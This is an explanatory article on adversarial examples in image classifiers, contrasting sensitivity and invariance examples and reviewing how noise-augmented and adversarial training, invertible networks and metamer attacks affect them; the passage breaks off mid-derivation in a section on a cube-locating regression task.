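# Training on noisy inputs and invariance-based adversarial examples

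## Two ways to fool a classifier, and two places to add noise

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs by kind of animal or scanned digits from 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which have a very large number of adjustable values (the weights) that a training procedure sets using labeled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known kind, the attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network's answer changes.

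A common defence is to train on altered copies of the data. The developer adds random noise to each training input, or searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the original answer anyway. This is sound as long as the changes are too small to affect what the picture shows. If the network is trained to keep its answer fixed under larger changes, those can include changes that turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. An attacker can then redraw the 3 as a 5, and the network will still output "3".

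### The true label and the oracle

A network receives a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales these numbers to run from 0 to 1. Pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 numbers. The network computes a score for every class from this list, and its prediction for an input $x$, written $f(x)$, is the class with the highest score. A digit classifier like this always outputs some digit, even for a picture of a shoe.

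The true label is what the input really is, and the oracle is the function that returns it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write the oracle as $\mathcal{O}$. It returns either one of the classes or $\bot$, a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could sensibly label. For digits and photographs, the oracle is in practice a group of people who agree on the label. For an invented problem, it can be an exact rule, such as "positive if the number is above zero".

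The oracle can label far more inputs than any dataset contains. People can read a digit that is tilted, off-centre or oddly drawn, while the digits in MNIST are upright and centred. So some inputs have a true label but will never appear in the training or test data, and a classifier's test score doesn't measure how well it handles them.

### Measuring a change

This literature mostly uses three norms to measure how small a change is. Suppose an attacker adds 0.3 to one pixel of a four-pixel picture and subtracts 0.4 from another, so the change is $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$. The table gives the size of this change under each norm, along with the sizes of two changes to an MNIST digit.

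| Norm | What it measures | The four-pixel change | One pixel from black to white | All 784 pixels shifted by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of pixels changed | 2 | 1 | 784 |
| $L_2$ | Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest change to any pixel | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

Which of the two MNIST changes is larger depends on the norm. An $L_\infty$ limit lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an $L_0$ limit lets an attacker change a few pixels completely. Carlini and Wagner don't say which norm is best because, they argue, no distance measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

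The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ limits how far the altered input $x^*$ can be from the original $x$, so that $\lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$. How much change this allows depends on the norm. Under $L_\infty$, a bound of 0.3 lets every pixel move by almost a third of its range, whereas under $L_2$, moving a single pixel that far uses up the whole bound.

### Sensitivity examples and invariance examples

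Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of failure. Both start from an input $x$ that the classifier gets right, so that $f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x) = y$.

A *sensitivity example* is an altered input $x^*$ for which

1. $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$: the prediction changes;
2. $\lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$: the alteration is within the bound.

An *invariance example* is an altered input $x^*$ for which

1. $f(x^*) = f(x)$: the prediction stays the same;
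2. $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot$: the true label changes, to another recognisable class;
3. $\lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$.

The second case is caused by excessive invariance, which means the classifier fails to respond to changes that alter the true label. The clause about $\bot$ is needed because a digit classifier cannot output "unreadable". Without the clause, scribbling over an 8 until nobody could read it would count as a successful attack, even though no digit would be the right answer.

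If only the classifier's final prediction has to stay the same, the definition of an invariance example needs a bound on the size of the change. Without one, ordinary misclassifications would qualify. Suppose the classifier misreads a 3 in the test set as an 8. That 3 has the same prediction as every correctly classified 8 but a different true label, so it would count as an invariance example for all of them. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced invariance examples, allowed changes of any size and also considered cases where a whole layer of the network's internal values stays fixed.

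Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, without a bound on the perturbation, the same input can be either kind of failure, depending on the starting point. The 3 misread as an 8 is an invariance example relative to an 8, because the true label has changed and the prediction hasn't, but it is a sensitivity example relative to a correctly classified 3. When perturbations are limited to $\varepsilon$, the kind of failure depends on which correctly classified inputs are within $\varepsilon$ of it.

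The definition of sensitivity examples above places no condition on the oracle. The true label is meant to stay the same, $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$, but Tramèr and colleagues state this as an assumption about all changes within $\varepsilon$, because a computer can check the prediction and the distance but not the true label. A more recent definition, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), explicitly requires the true label to stay the same. From here on, "sensitivity example" includes that requirement.

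Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, examined what happens when the prediction at the altered input is compared with the earlier prediction $f(x)$, the earlier true label $\mathcal{O}(x)$, or the new true label $\mathcal{O}(x^*)$. All three comparisons agree if the classifier was right to begin with and nearby inputs share a true label, a condition they call "truth proximity". If truth proximity fails, the comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose someone redraws a 3 as a 5 within the bound and the classifier correctly switches to "5". Comparing with $f(x)$ or $\mathcal{O}(x)$ would count this as a successful attack, but would not count it as one if the classifier wrongly kept predicting "3". Only the comparison with $\mathcal{O}(x^*)$ gets both cases right, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that people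 seldom use it because nobody has labels for the altered inputs.

Removing one failure need not remove the other. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) consider the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same answer. If that answer is 7, no change to an input can alter the prediction, so the classifier has no sensitivity examples, but every 7 that somebody turns into another digit is an invariance example. The classifier is wrong about nine of the ten digits, yet a test that only tried to change its predictions would detect no failures.

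### Three training objectives

Training needs a loss $\ell$, a number that is large when the network's output disagrees with the label. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The ordinary procedure and the two that use altered copies then look like this, in a form close to that of Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary training:}\quad & \min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,\big]\\[4pt]
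\text{noise-augmented training:}\quad & \min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\,\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\,\big]\Big]\\[4pt]
\text{adversarial training:}\quad & \min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Noise-augmented training adds random noise $\delta$ to the input and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the result. The noise is usually Gaussian, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Gaussian noise has no maximum length, but its typical length is predictable. With $\sigma = 0.1$ on a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the $L_2$ length is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$.

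Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) repeatedly nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the result back inside the bound if it leaves. They then update the weights using the most damaging input the search found.

The average loss over the allowed changes to an input can be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, and one in a thousand allowed changes makes the prediction wrong. If the noise picks evenly among those changes, the noise-augmented loss at that input is 0.001, while the adversarial loss is 1. Robey and colleagues describe averaging over noise as too weak to protect against small worst-case changes, and adversarial training as prone to overcompensating for rare events.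 A result about one of these procedures therefore may not apply to the other.

### The copied label

Both procedures that alter the input give $x + \delta$ the clean input's label, $y = \mathcal{O}(x)$, however $\delta$ has changed the picture. The correct label would be $\mathcal{O}(x+\delta)$, but getting it would require a person to label each altered copy, and training generates new copies at every step.

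Researchers acknowledge this assumption. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) write Gaussian augmentation as a formula that shows the label being copied, and note that such methods assume all examples near a training input share its class. Mądry and colleagues want the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, which would justify copying the label. The dispute is therefore about how far from a training input the assumption holds.

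It stretches as far as the nearest input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues define

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},$$

the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into something else recognisable. While $\varepsilon$ stays below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, no allowed change turns $x$ into a member of another class. Above it, at least one allowed change makes the copied label false. If adversarial training then fully succeeds at $x$, and the classifier outputs $y$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$, it has an invariance example there by definition.

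Suppose the rule is "positive if the number is above zero" and a training input is 0.2, so $\varepsilon^* = 0.2$. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ pushes about 16% of the noisy copies below zero, but they keep the label "positive". An adversarial search with a bound of 0.3 can also reach below zero, and its effect is worse. If the classifier already follows the true rule, it disagrees with the training label only on these mislabelled copies, so a search for the worst case will select them, whereas random noise produces them only about 16% of the time.

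In images with thousands of pixels, the direction of a change matters at least as much as its length. Tramèr and colleagues replace the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of $L_2$ length 19. They also add random noise of the same length to the original photograph, and the noise is barely visible. No single bound on length separates the changes that matter from those that don't, because a bound above 19 includes the pineapple and a bound below 19 gives no protection against longer, meaningless changes. The comparison also suggests that copying labels is much safer for random noise than for changes of equal length found by a worst-case search, because a random draw has practically no chance of producing a pineapple. But correct labels don't guarantee that a network trained on noise will still respond to the pineapple.

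Copying the label can also be correct. Diochnos and colleagues observe that in some problems the goal is to recover the original input's label from a corrupted version. If a bad scanner has smudged a 3 on a cheque until it looks like an 8, the bank wants "3". If a forger has redrawn the 3 as an 8, and the task is to read what the cheque now shows, the right answer is "8", even though the pixels could be identical in the two cases. Invariance examples belong to the second kind of task, where the correct label depends on the input as altered.

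### Noise at query time

The noise discussed so far is added during training and affects the network's weights. Query-time noise is added after training, when the program adds random noise to the submitted input, or applies a random transformation to it, and runs the network on the result with its weights unchanged. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) treat the training and prediction phases as separate possible sources of error. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) give each phase its own noise level, $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ at prediction. An ordinary network classifies noisy inputs when $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta > 0$, and a noise-trained network classifies clean inputs when $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta = 0$. Randomized smoothing, which predicts by majority vote over many noisy copies of the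 input, normally uses noise in both phases. Practitioners tend to set the two levels equal, though Pal and Sulam argue that they need not be.

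## Images whose content is replaced while the network's output stays the same

Excessive invariance doesn't require noise in training. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues found invariance examples in networks that had no defence against adversarial examples. Their MNIST training used small random shifts of the digits and dequantisation, a routine step that adds less than one grey level of noise to each pixel. So if a noise-trained network has invariance examples, the noise may not be the cause. Comparing it with the same network trained without noise would test this.

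### Joining one image's scores to another image's content

An ordinary digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores, so many different images must produce the same scores. Much of this is desirable, since the thickness of a pen stroke shouldn't affect the answer, but it is a failure when images of different digits produce the same scores. This failure is hard to check for in an ordinary network because the layers discard information, and nobody can work back from the scores to all the images that would produce them.

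Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network whose input can be computed from its output. Its basic block splits the incoming values into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a$ together with $b + m(a)$, where $m$ is a small neural network. Since $a$ comes out unchanged, one can recover $b$ by computing $m(a)$ again and subtracting it. A stack of these blocks loses no information and outputs as many values as it receives. The first few output values, $z_s$, serve as the class scores. The rest, $z_n$, are "nuisance variables" that do not affect the prediction. A 784-pixel digit would give ten scores and 774 nuisance variables.

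Writing $F$ for the whole network, the attack has three steps:

1. Run one image, say a 3, through the network and keep its scores $z_s$.
2. Run a second image, say a 7, through the network and keep its nuisance variables $\tilde z_n$.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards, which gives the image $x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$.

The attack gives the new image exactly the same scores as the 3. Jacobsen and colleagues call it a metamer, a term that vision scientists use for physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. To a person, the image looked like the 7. If the scores captured what makes a 3 a 3, it should have looked like a 3, perhaps in the handwriting of the 7.

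The same thing happened on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A metamer could show the content of one photograph while the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as another. Unusually poor accuracy doesn't explain this, since the network misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two versions of a widely used design. The evidence is visual, though. Jacobsen and colleagues printed sample images, including a randomly drawn batch in which some had coloured artefacts, but reported no success rate based on human labels.

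They also attacked ResNet-152, which isn't invertible. They took a photograph and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 steps until the network's 1,000 scores for it approximately matched those for a second photograph. They set no limit on how much the pixels could change, but the picture kept its original content. The adjusted picture is an invariance example relative to the second photograph and a sensitivity example relative to the first. A defence against sensitivity examples might therefore also remove some unbounded invariance examples like this one.

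### A classifier that ignores one coordinate

Jacobsen and colleagues repeated the test on a synthetic problem in which the true label of any input can be computed exactly. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions on a sphere of radius 1 or 10, and the label identifies the sphere. Their invertible network trained on 500,000 points and made no errors on another 100,000. But on a flat slice through a point and its metamer, they could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. They conclude that a shortage of data didn't cause this invariance.

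They explain how this can happen with a hand-built classifier. It measures the length of the input using only the first 99 coordinates and answers "outer" if that length is above 5.5. On a random point of the outer sphere, a single coordinate is typically about 1 in size, so the other 99 still give a length of about $\sqrt{100 - 1} \approx 9.95$. The classifier would make a mistake only if the ignored coordinate exceeded about 8.35, which practically never happens by chance but is easy for an attacker to arrange. Changing the last coordinate of the inner point $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ to $\sqrt{99}$ gives a point of length 10, but the classifier still measures a length of 1. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this type can score perfectly on sampled data, and that its accuracy falls to chance when an attacker changes the ignored coordinate.

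### Why cross-entropy permits this

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1, whatever evidence the network uses. If the top half of a digit is enough to identify it in the training data, the network can bring the loss close to zero using the top half alone, and training then does almost nothing to make it use the bottom half as well.

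Jacobsen and colleagues make this precise with mutual information, $I(y;x)$, which measures how much knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$. Since the invertible network loses nothing, $z_s$ and $z_n$ together contain all the information in the input, and it can be divided up in two ways:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n).$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$ is the information about the digit that the nuisance variables add for someone who already knows the scores. With ten equally common digits, identifying the digit takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A perfectly trained classifier has all 3.3 bits in its scores, so the nuisance variables add nothing, although they could still contain the same 3.3 bits.

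On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the digit from the nuisance variables $z_n$ alone. Its test error was 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores. The values that the network's prediction ignores therefore identified the digit at least as well as the values it uses. This fits what the metamers look like, since the nuisance variables of a 7 are enough to identify it as a 7.

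### A loss that empties the nuisance variables

Their remedy, which they describe as the first designed specifically for excessive invariance, is to remove information about the class from $z_n$. They add a second classifier $q$ to the training, which has to guess the label from the nuisance variables:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big].$$

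Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the main network and $\phi$ for those of the second classifier. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is 0 when $q$ identifies the digit with certainty, and $\log(1/10) \approx -2.3$ when $q$ gives every digit the same probability. Updating $\phi$ makes $q$ better at predicting the digit from $z_n$, and updating $\theta$ removes the information $q$ used from $z_n$. Jacobsen and colleagues call this independence cross-entropy, and they add a further term that encourages $z_s$ and $z_n$ to vary independently.

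They also prove a guarantee. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that $I(y;z_n) = 0$, and an attacker then alters the inputs. Assume that the alteration puts no new label information into $z_n$, and that the scores tell at least as much about the label on their own as they add to $z_n$, so $I(y;z_s \mid z_n) \le I(y;z_s)$. Then, for the altered inputs,

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n) = I(y;z_s \mid z_n) \le I(y;z_s).$$

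The scores can't contain more information about the label than the input they come from, so the two quantities must be equal, and the scores contain all the information the altered input has about its label. This doesn't guarantee correct predictions, because the scores could contain that information even when the highest score belongs to the wrong class.

The new loss helped a lot on MNIST and hardly changed the test error (0.38% instead of 0.39%). When Jacobsen and colleagues gradually replaced one digit's nuisance variables with another's, the digit's style changed but its identity didn't. A fresh classifier trained on the nuisance variables now had an error of 27.7%, up from 0.34%. They interpret this as a loss of most of the label information, but the classifier still identified the digit 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The guarantee assumes that the nuisance variables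 contain no information about the label, which wasn't true of this network.

A second test used shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST in which every training image contains an extra clue to its class. In one variant, the clue is the position of a single pixel on the left edge, and the test images lack this pixel. In the other, the clue is the type of background texture, which is specific to each digit in the training images but random in the test images. The table gives the error on the test images.

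| Network and loss | Pixel clue removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All of these networks had training errors below 1%. These failures show how much the networks relied on the clue rather than the digit, but they aren't invariance examples themselves, because removing one pixel doesn't change which digit the image shows. Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points by comparing the last row with the first, but those rows differ in architecture as well as loss. With the architecture held fixed, the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. The researchers tested the loss only on MNIST and shiftMNIST, and it requires an invertible network.

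### Walking from one photograph to another

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed an attack that works on ordinary networks, called Level Set Traversal. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network's confidence in "goose" (the probability it gives that class) stays high. Each step goes as follows:

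1. Compute the difference $\Delta x = x_{\text{target}} - x$ between the target and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss for "goose" rises fastest.
3. Subtract the part of $\Delta x$ that lies along $g$, and move 1% of what remains: $x \leftarrow x + 0.01\left(\Delta x - \frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$.
4. Adjust each pixel value by up to 0.002 to push the confidence in "goose" back up.
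5. Stop if the confidence has dropped more than 0.2 below its starting value.

The search runs for up to 400 steps. Moving at right angles to the gradient leaves the confidence almost unchanged and barely restricts the search. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it can change in 150,528 independent directions, and the third step rules out only one of them.

Their measurements on an ordinary ResNet-50 suggest that the obstacle is small. With no obstacle, closing 1% of the remaining distance at each step would leave 37% of it after every 100 steps. The root-mean-square difference from the target fell at almost exactly that rate, from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, so keeping the network confident in "goose" hardly slowed the search. The final image looked like a terrier, but the network classified it as a goose with very high confidence.

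Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes this worse by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the image transformer DeiT-S. The adversarial training used an $L_\infty$ bound of 4/255, or about 0.016. They used about 1,000 source images with five targets each. They also measured how far the high-confidence region extends between the final images. For each source, they drew triangles with the source at one corner and two final images at the others, and averaged the confidence in the source class over 66 blends of the three.

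| Network | Root-mean-square distance from target | Largest pixel difference from target | Confidence on source image | Average confidence over triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

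Adversarial training did better as measured by distance, since the search ended further from the target on both adversarially trained networks. Some of the final images contained visible traces of the source but still looked much more like the target.

Adversarial training had mixed effects on average confidence across the triangles. For ResNet-50, it raised the average from 0.56 to 0.83, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that it makes networks less responsive to changes well beyond the range used in training. For DeiT-S, however, the average fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, three adversarially trained networks averaged between 0.79 and 0.89, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary one. For those three, at least 99% of the triangle was within 0.1 of the source confidence, compared with 81% for the ordinary network, but this threshold was easier for them to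 meet because they were much less confident on the source images.

The triangle measure is also confounded by how close the search gets to the target. It rises when the search stops short, because the corners of the triangle are then closer to the source. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the average was 0.91 after 100 steps and 0.56 after 400. The search stops shorter on adversarially trained networks, so this probably explains some of the rise from 0.56 to 0.83, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The ordinary network averaged 0.70 after 200 steps, when its final images were 0.052 from the target, and 0.61 after 300 steps, when they were 0.019 away. The adversarially trained network scored 0.83 at a distance of 0.029. This is reasonable evidence that the region is larger for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but there is little evidence of a general rule. None of these comparisons included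 a network trained on random noise.

### Representations and decisions

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found what looks like the opposite effect. They adjusted one photograph until a network's representation of it (the values in the last layer before the class scores) matched the representation of a second photograph. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the adjusted photograph still looked like the first one, much as in the ResNet-152 attack. On a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an $L_2$ bound, it came to resemble the second, so this network gave similar representations only to images with similar content.

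Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the pixels could move. A small change to the picture could bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target's. For the adversarially trained network, this became possible only when the limit was far larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. They take this as a sign that the improvement isn't merely a side effect of the network being stable close to each training image. The result also held for pictures from classes the network had never seen.

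Tramèr and colleagues reply that this result and theirs address different questions, since they study the network's final classification and changes within a bound. Matching representations is a much stricter condition than matching predictions, because two images with the same representation must have the same scores and prediction, but two images with the same prediction can have different representations. Suppose a network with two classes, "3" and "5", gives a picture of a 3 the scores 9 and 1. Someone redraws it as a 5, and the scores become 3 and 2. The scores have changed a lot, but the prediction is still "3". Engstrom and colleagues' test would not count this as a failure, but the redrawn digit is an invariance example.

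The two findings are therefore compatible. An attack that changes one photograph to match the representation of another is a search for a sensitivity example for the first, and adversarial training is designed to make those hard to find. Adversarial training does not protect against a change within $\varepsilon$ that alters the true label, because it trains the network to keep the original label, which is then wrong. In Tramèr and colleagues' bounded attacks on digits, adversarially trained networks did worse than undefended ones.

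### Tests on later models

*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) found similar mismatches in ImageBind, a newer kind of model that converts pictures and other kinds of data into lists of numbers called embeddings. Pictures with very different content had almost identical embeddings, and ImageBind put them in the same class. Each also looked indistinguishable from a picture with a different embedding, so, as with ResNet-152, it was a sensitivity example when compared with that picture.

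*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) ran a related test on models that score how well a caption fits a picture, altering the caption instead of the picture. When the altered caption named a different object, one version of OpenAI's CLIP responded correctly in 95% of cases, but a version of SigLIP, a similar model, did so in only 47%. When the caption gave the wrong number of objects, CLIP responded correctly in 66% of cases.

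Other researchers have asked people to identify metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a 2023 experiment by Feather and colleagues, who generated images to match a network's internal values at successive layers. Images matched at early layers were still fairly recognisable, but those matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people identified them at close to chance. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable than the other methods they tested did, but not fully recognisable. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that metamers from the late layers of single networks were unrecognisable. Matching several networks at once made them easier to recognise, which suggests that some of the invariance is specific to each network. An image that looks like noise isn't an invariance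 example in the sense used here, because the oracle would return $\bot$. These experiments address the broader question of how far a network's invariances differ from human ones.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained under an $L_2$ bound of 3. They started with an image that strongly activates one output, such as the one for "cup". They then searched for images that differed from it as much as possible at a chosen layer while that output stayed close to its original value. The outputs matched only loosely, with an average drop of 34% in the first trials on the adversarially trained network. Searches on raw pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while searches on middle and deep layers mostly changed texture and pose.

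Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 classes, and gave other networks the same task. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall, in line with Feather and colleagues' result. But this advantage shrank when the search worked on deeper layers, because those images became harder to recognise while images from the ordinary network became easier. Adversarial training against small pixel changes seems to bring a network's invariances closer to human ones at the level of pixels, but much less so for changes in texture and pose.

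## Gaussian noise in training, tested where the right answer can be computed

Random noise almost never changes an input's correct label, so it is less obvious why noise-augmented training would teach a network to ignore changes that matter than why adversarial training would. The explanation lies in how the noise affects the loss.

### A penalty on responding

Consider a network with one numerical output $N(x)$, a correct answer $c$, and the squared error $(N(x)-c)^2$ as its loss. If the input has Gaussian noise $\delta$ with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, the output is approximately

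$$N(x+\delta) \approx N(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each pixel, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. To get the average loss, subtract $c$, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of $\delta$ average to zero because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. The average of $\delta_i^2$ is $\sigma^2$, and the average of $\delta_i\delta_j$ for two different pixels is zero. Leaving out terms of order $\sigma^4$ and above gives

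$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(N(x+\delta)-c)^2\big] \approx (N(x)-c)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,(N(x)-c)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the second derivatives for the individual pixels. The ordinary loss comes first, and the term with $H$ disappears once the network fits the clean input, since $N(x)-c$ is then zero. This leaves $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, a penalty that is zero only when the output doesn't respond to a small change in any pixel. Training on slightly noisy images is therefore close to ordinary training with an added preference for being flat around each image. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, credit this equivalence to a 1995 paper by Bishop.

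The penalty doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it discourages responding to a real change as much as responding to meaningless speckle. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, the correct answer is $x$, and the network can only compute $N(x) = ax$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the average loss is $(a-1)^2 + 0.25a^2$, which is smallest at $a = 0.8$. If someone changes the input by 1, the correct answer also changes by 1, but the prediction changes by only 0.8. This is the best response if the aim is to recover the original $x$ from a noisy reading, but it is too weak if the change is real.

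A more flexible network can get a low loss in another way. Suppose there are two training inputs, 0 and 1, whose correct answers are also 0 and 1, and the noise has $\sigma = 0.2$. The function with the lowest average loss outputs, at each point $z$, the average of the two answers weighted by how likely each training input was to end up at $z$:

$$N(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2z-1)/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

The function's slope is about 0.0001 at the two training inputs and 6.25 halfway between them. If the true answer rises steadily from 0 to 1, the correct slope is 1 everywhere, so the function barely responds to changes near the training inputs and responds far too much between them. Only a network with enough weights can fit a step-like function of this kind across thousands of images.

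Some developers have wanted this flatness. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, compared a network's outputs on a clean image and a noisy copy, and added the difference to the loss. They aimed to stop compression, resizing and cropping from changing the output. They applied the original loss only to clean images, because ordinary noise augmentation had reduced performance. On a task that ranked images by similarity, it had lowered the score from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 5,065 with $\sigma = 0.2$.

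### Locating a cube

Testing whether flattening causes excessive invariance requires knowing how the correct answer changes with the input. *Training Image Derivatives* (Avrutskiy, 2023) uses a task where this can be computed. A program draws a cube as a 41-by-41-pixel greyscale image, and the network must output the coordinates of three corners, which determine the other five. This is a regression task, so the output is a set of numbers rather than a class.

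The cube always has the same size, but the program moves it and rotates it by up to 22.5 degrees about any axis. Its position and its rotation each take three numbers to describe, so the pictures form a six-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all lists of 1,681 pixel values. Avrutskiy used 97,020 pictures for training and 20,160 for testing.

The oracle returns the cube whose picture is closest to the input:

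$$\mathcal{O}(F) = \arg\min_{C}\ \lVert I(C) - F\rVert^2,$$

where $F$ is any picture and $I(C)$ is the program's picture of cube $C$. There is no garbage class, so even pure noise has a "correct" cube. In a badly distorted picture a person might see a different cube from the one this rule picks, but the rule gives an exact answer without human judges.

Avrutskiy found how this answer responds to small changes without searching through all possible cubes. For each of the six motions, he computed an image showing how fast each pixel changes as the cube starts to move. Given a small change $D$ to a picture, he took the combination of these six images closest to $D$. That combination corresponds to a motion of the cube, and the oracle's answer changes by that motion. Any part of $D$ at right angles to all six images has no first-order effect on the answer. This is true of 1,675 of the 1,681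 independent directions in which a picture can change.

Random noise is therefore almost entirely irrelevant to the cube's position. With $\sigma = 0.055$, its typical $L_2$ length is $0.055 \times \sqrt{1681} \approx 2.3$, but the part in the six relevant directions is only about $0.055 \times \sqrt{6} \approx 0.13$. Giving the noisy picture the clean picture's answer is slightly wrong but a good approximation. But the gradient penalty covers all 1,681 directions, including the six in which the network's output should change.

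### Changing the cube or changing the prediction

Let $\nabla N_1$ be the gradient of the network's first output and $\nabla\mathcal{O}_1$ the gradient of the oracle's. Avrutskiy derives two directions of attack from them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{inv}} &= \nabla \mathcal{O}_1 - \frac{\nabla N_1\cdot\nabla \mathcal{O}_1}{\lVert\nabla N_1\rVert^2}\,\nabla N_1,\\[4pt]
D_{\text{sen}} &= \nabla N_1 - \frac{\nabla N_1\cdot\nabla \mathcal{O}_1}{\lVert\nabla \mathcal{O}_1\rVert^2}\,\nabla \mathcal{O}_1.
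\end{aligned}
$$

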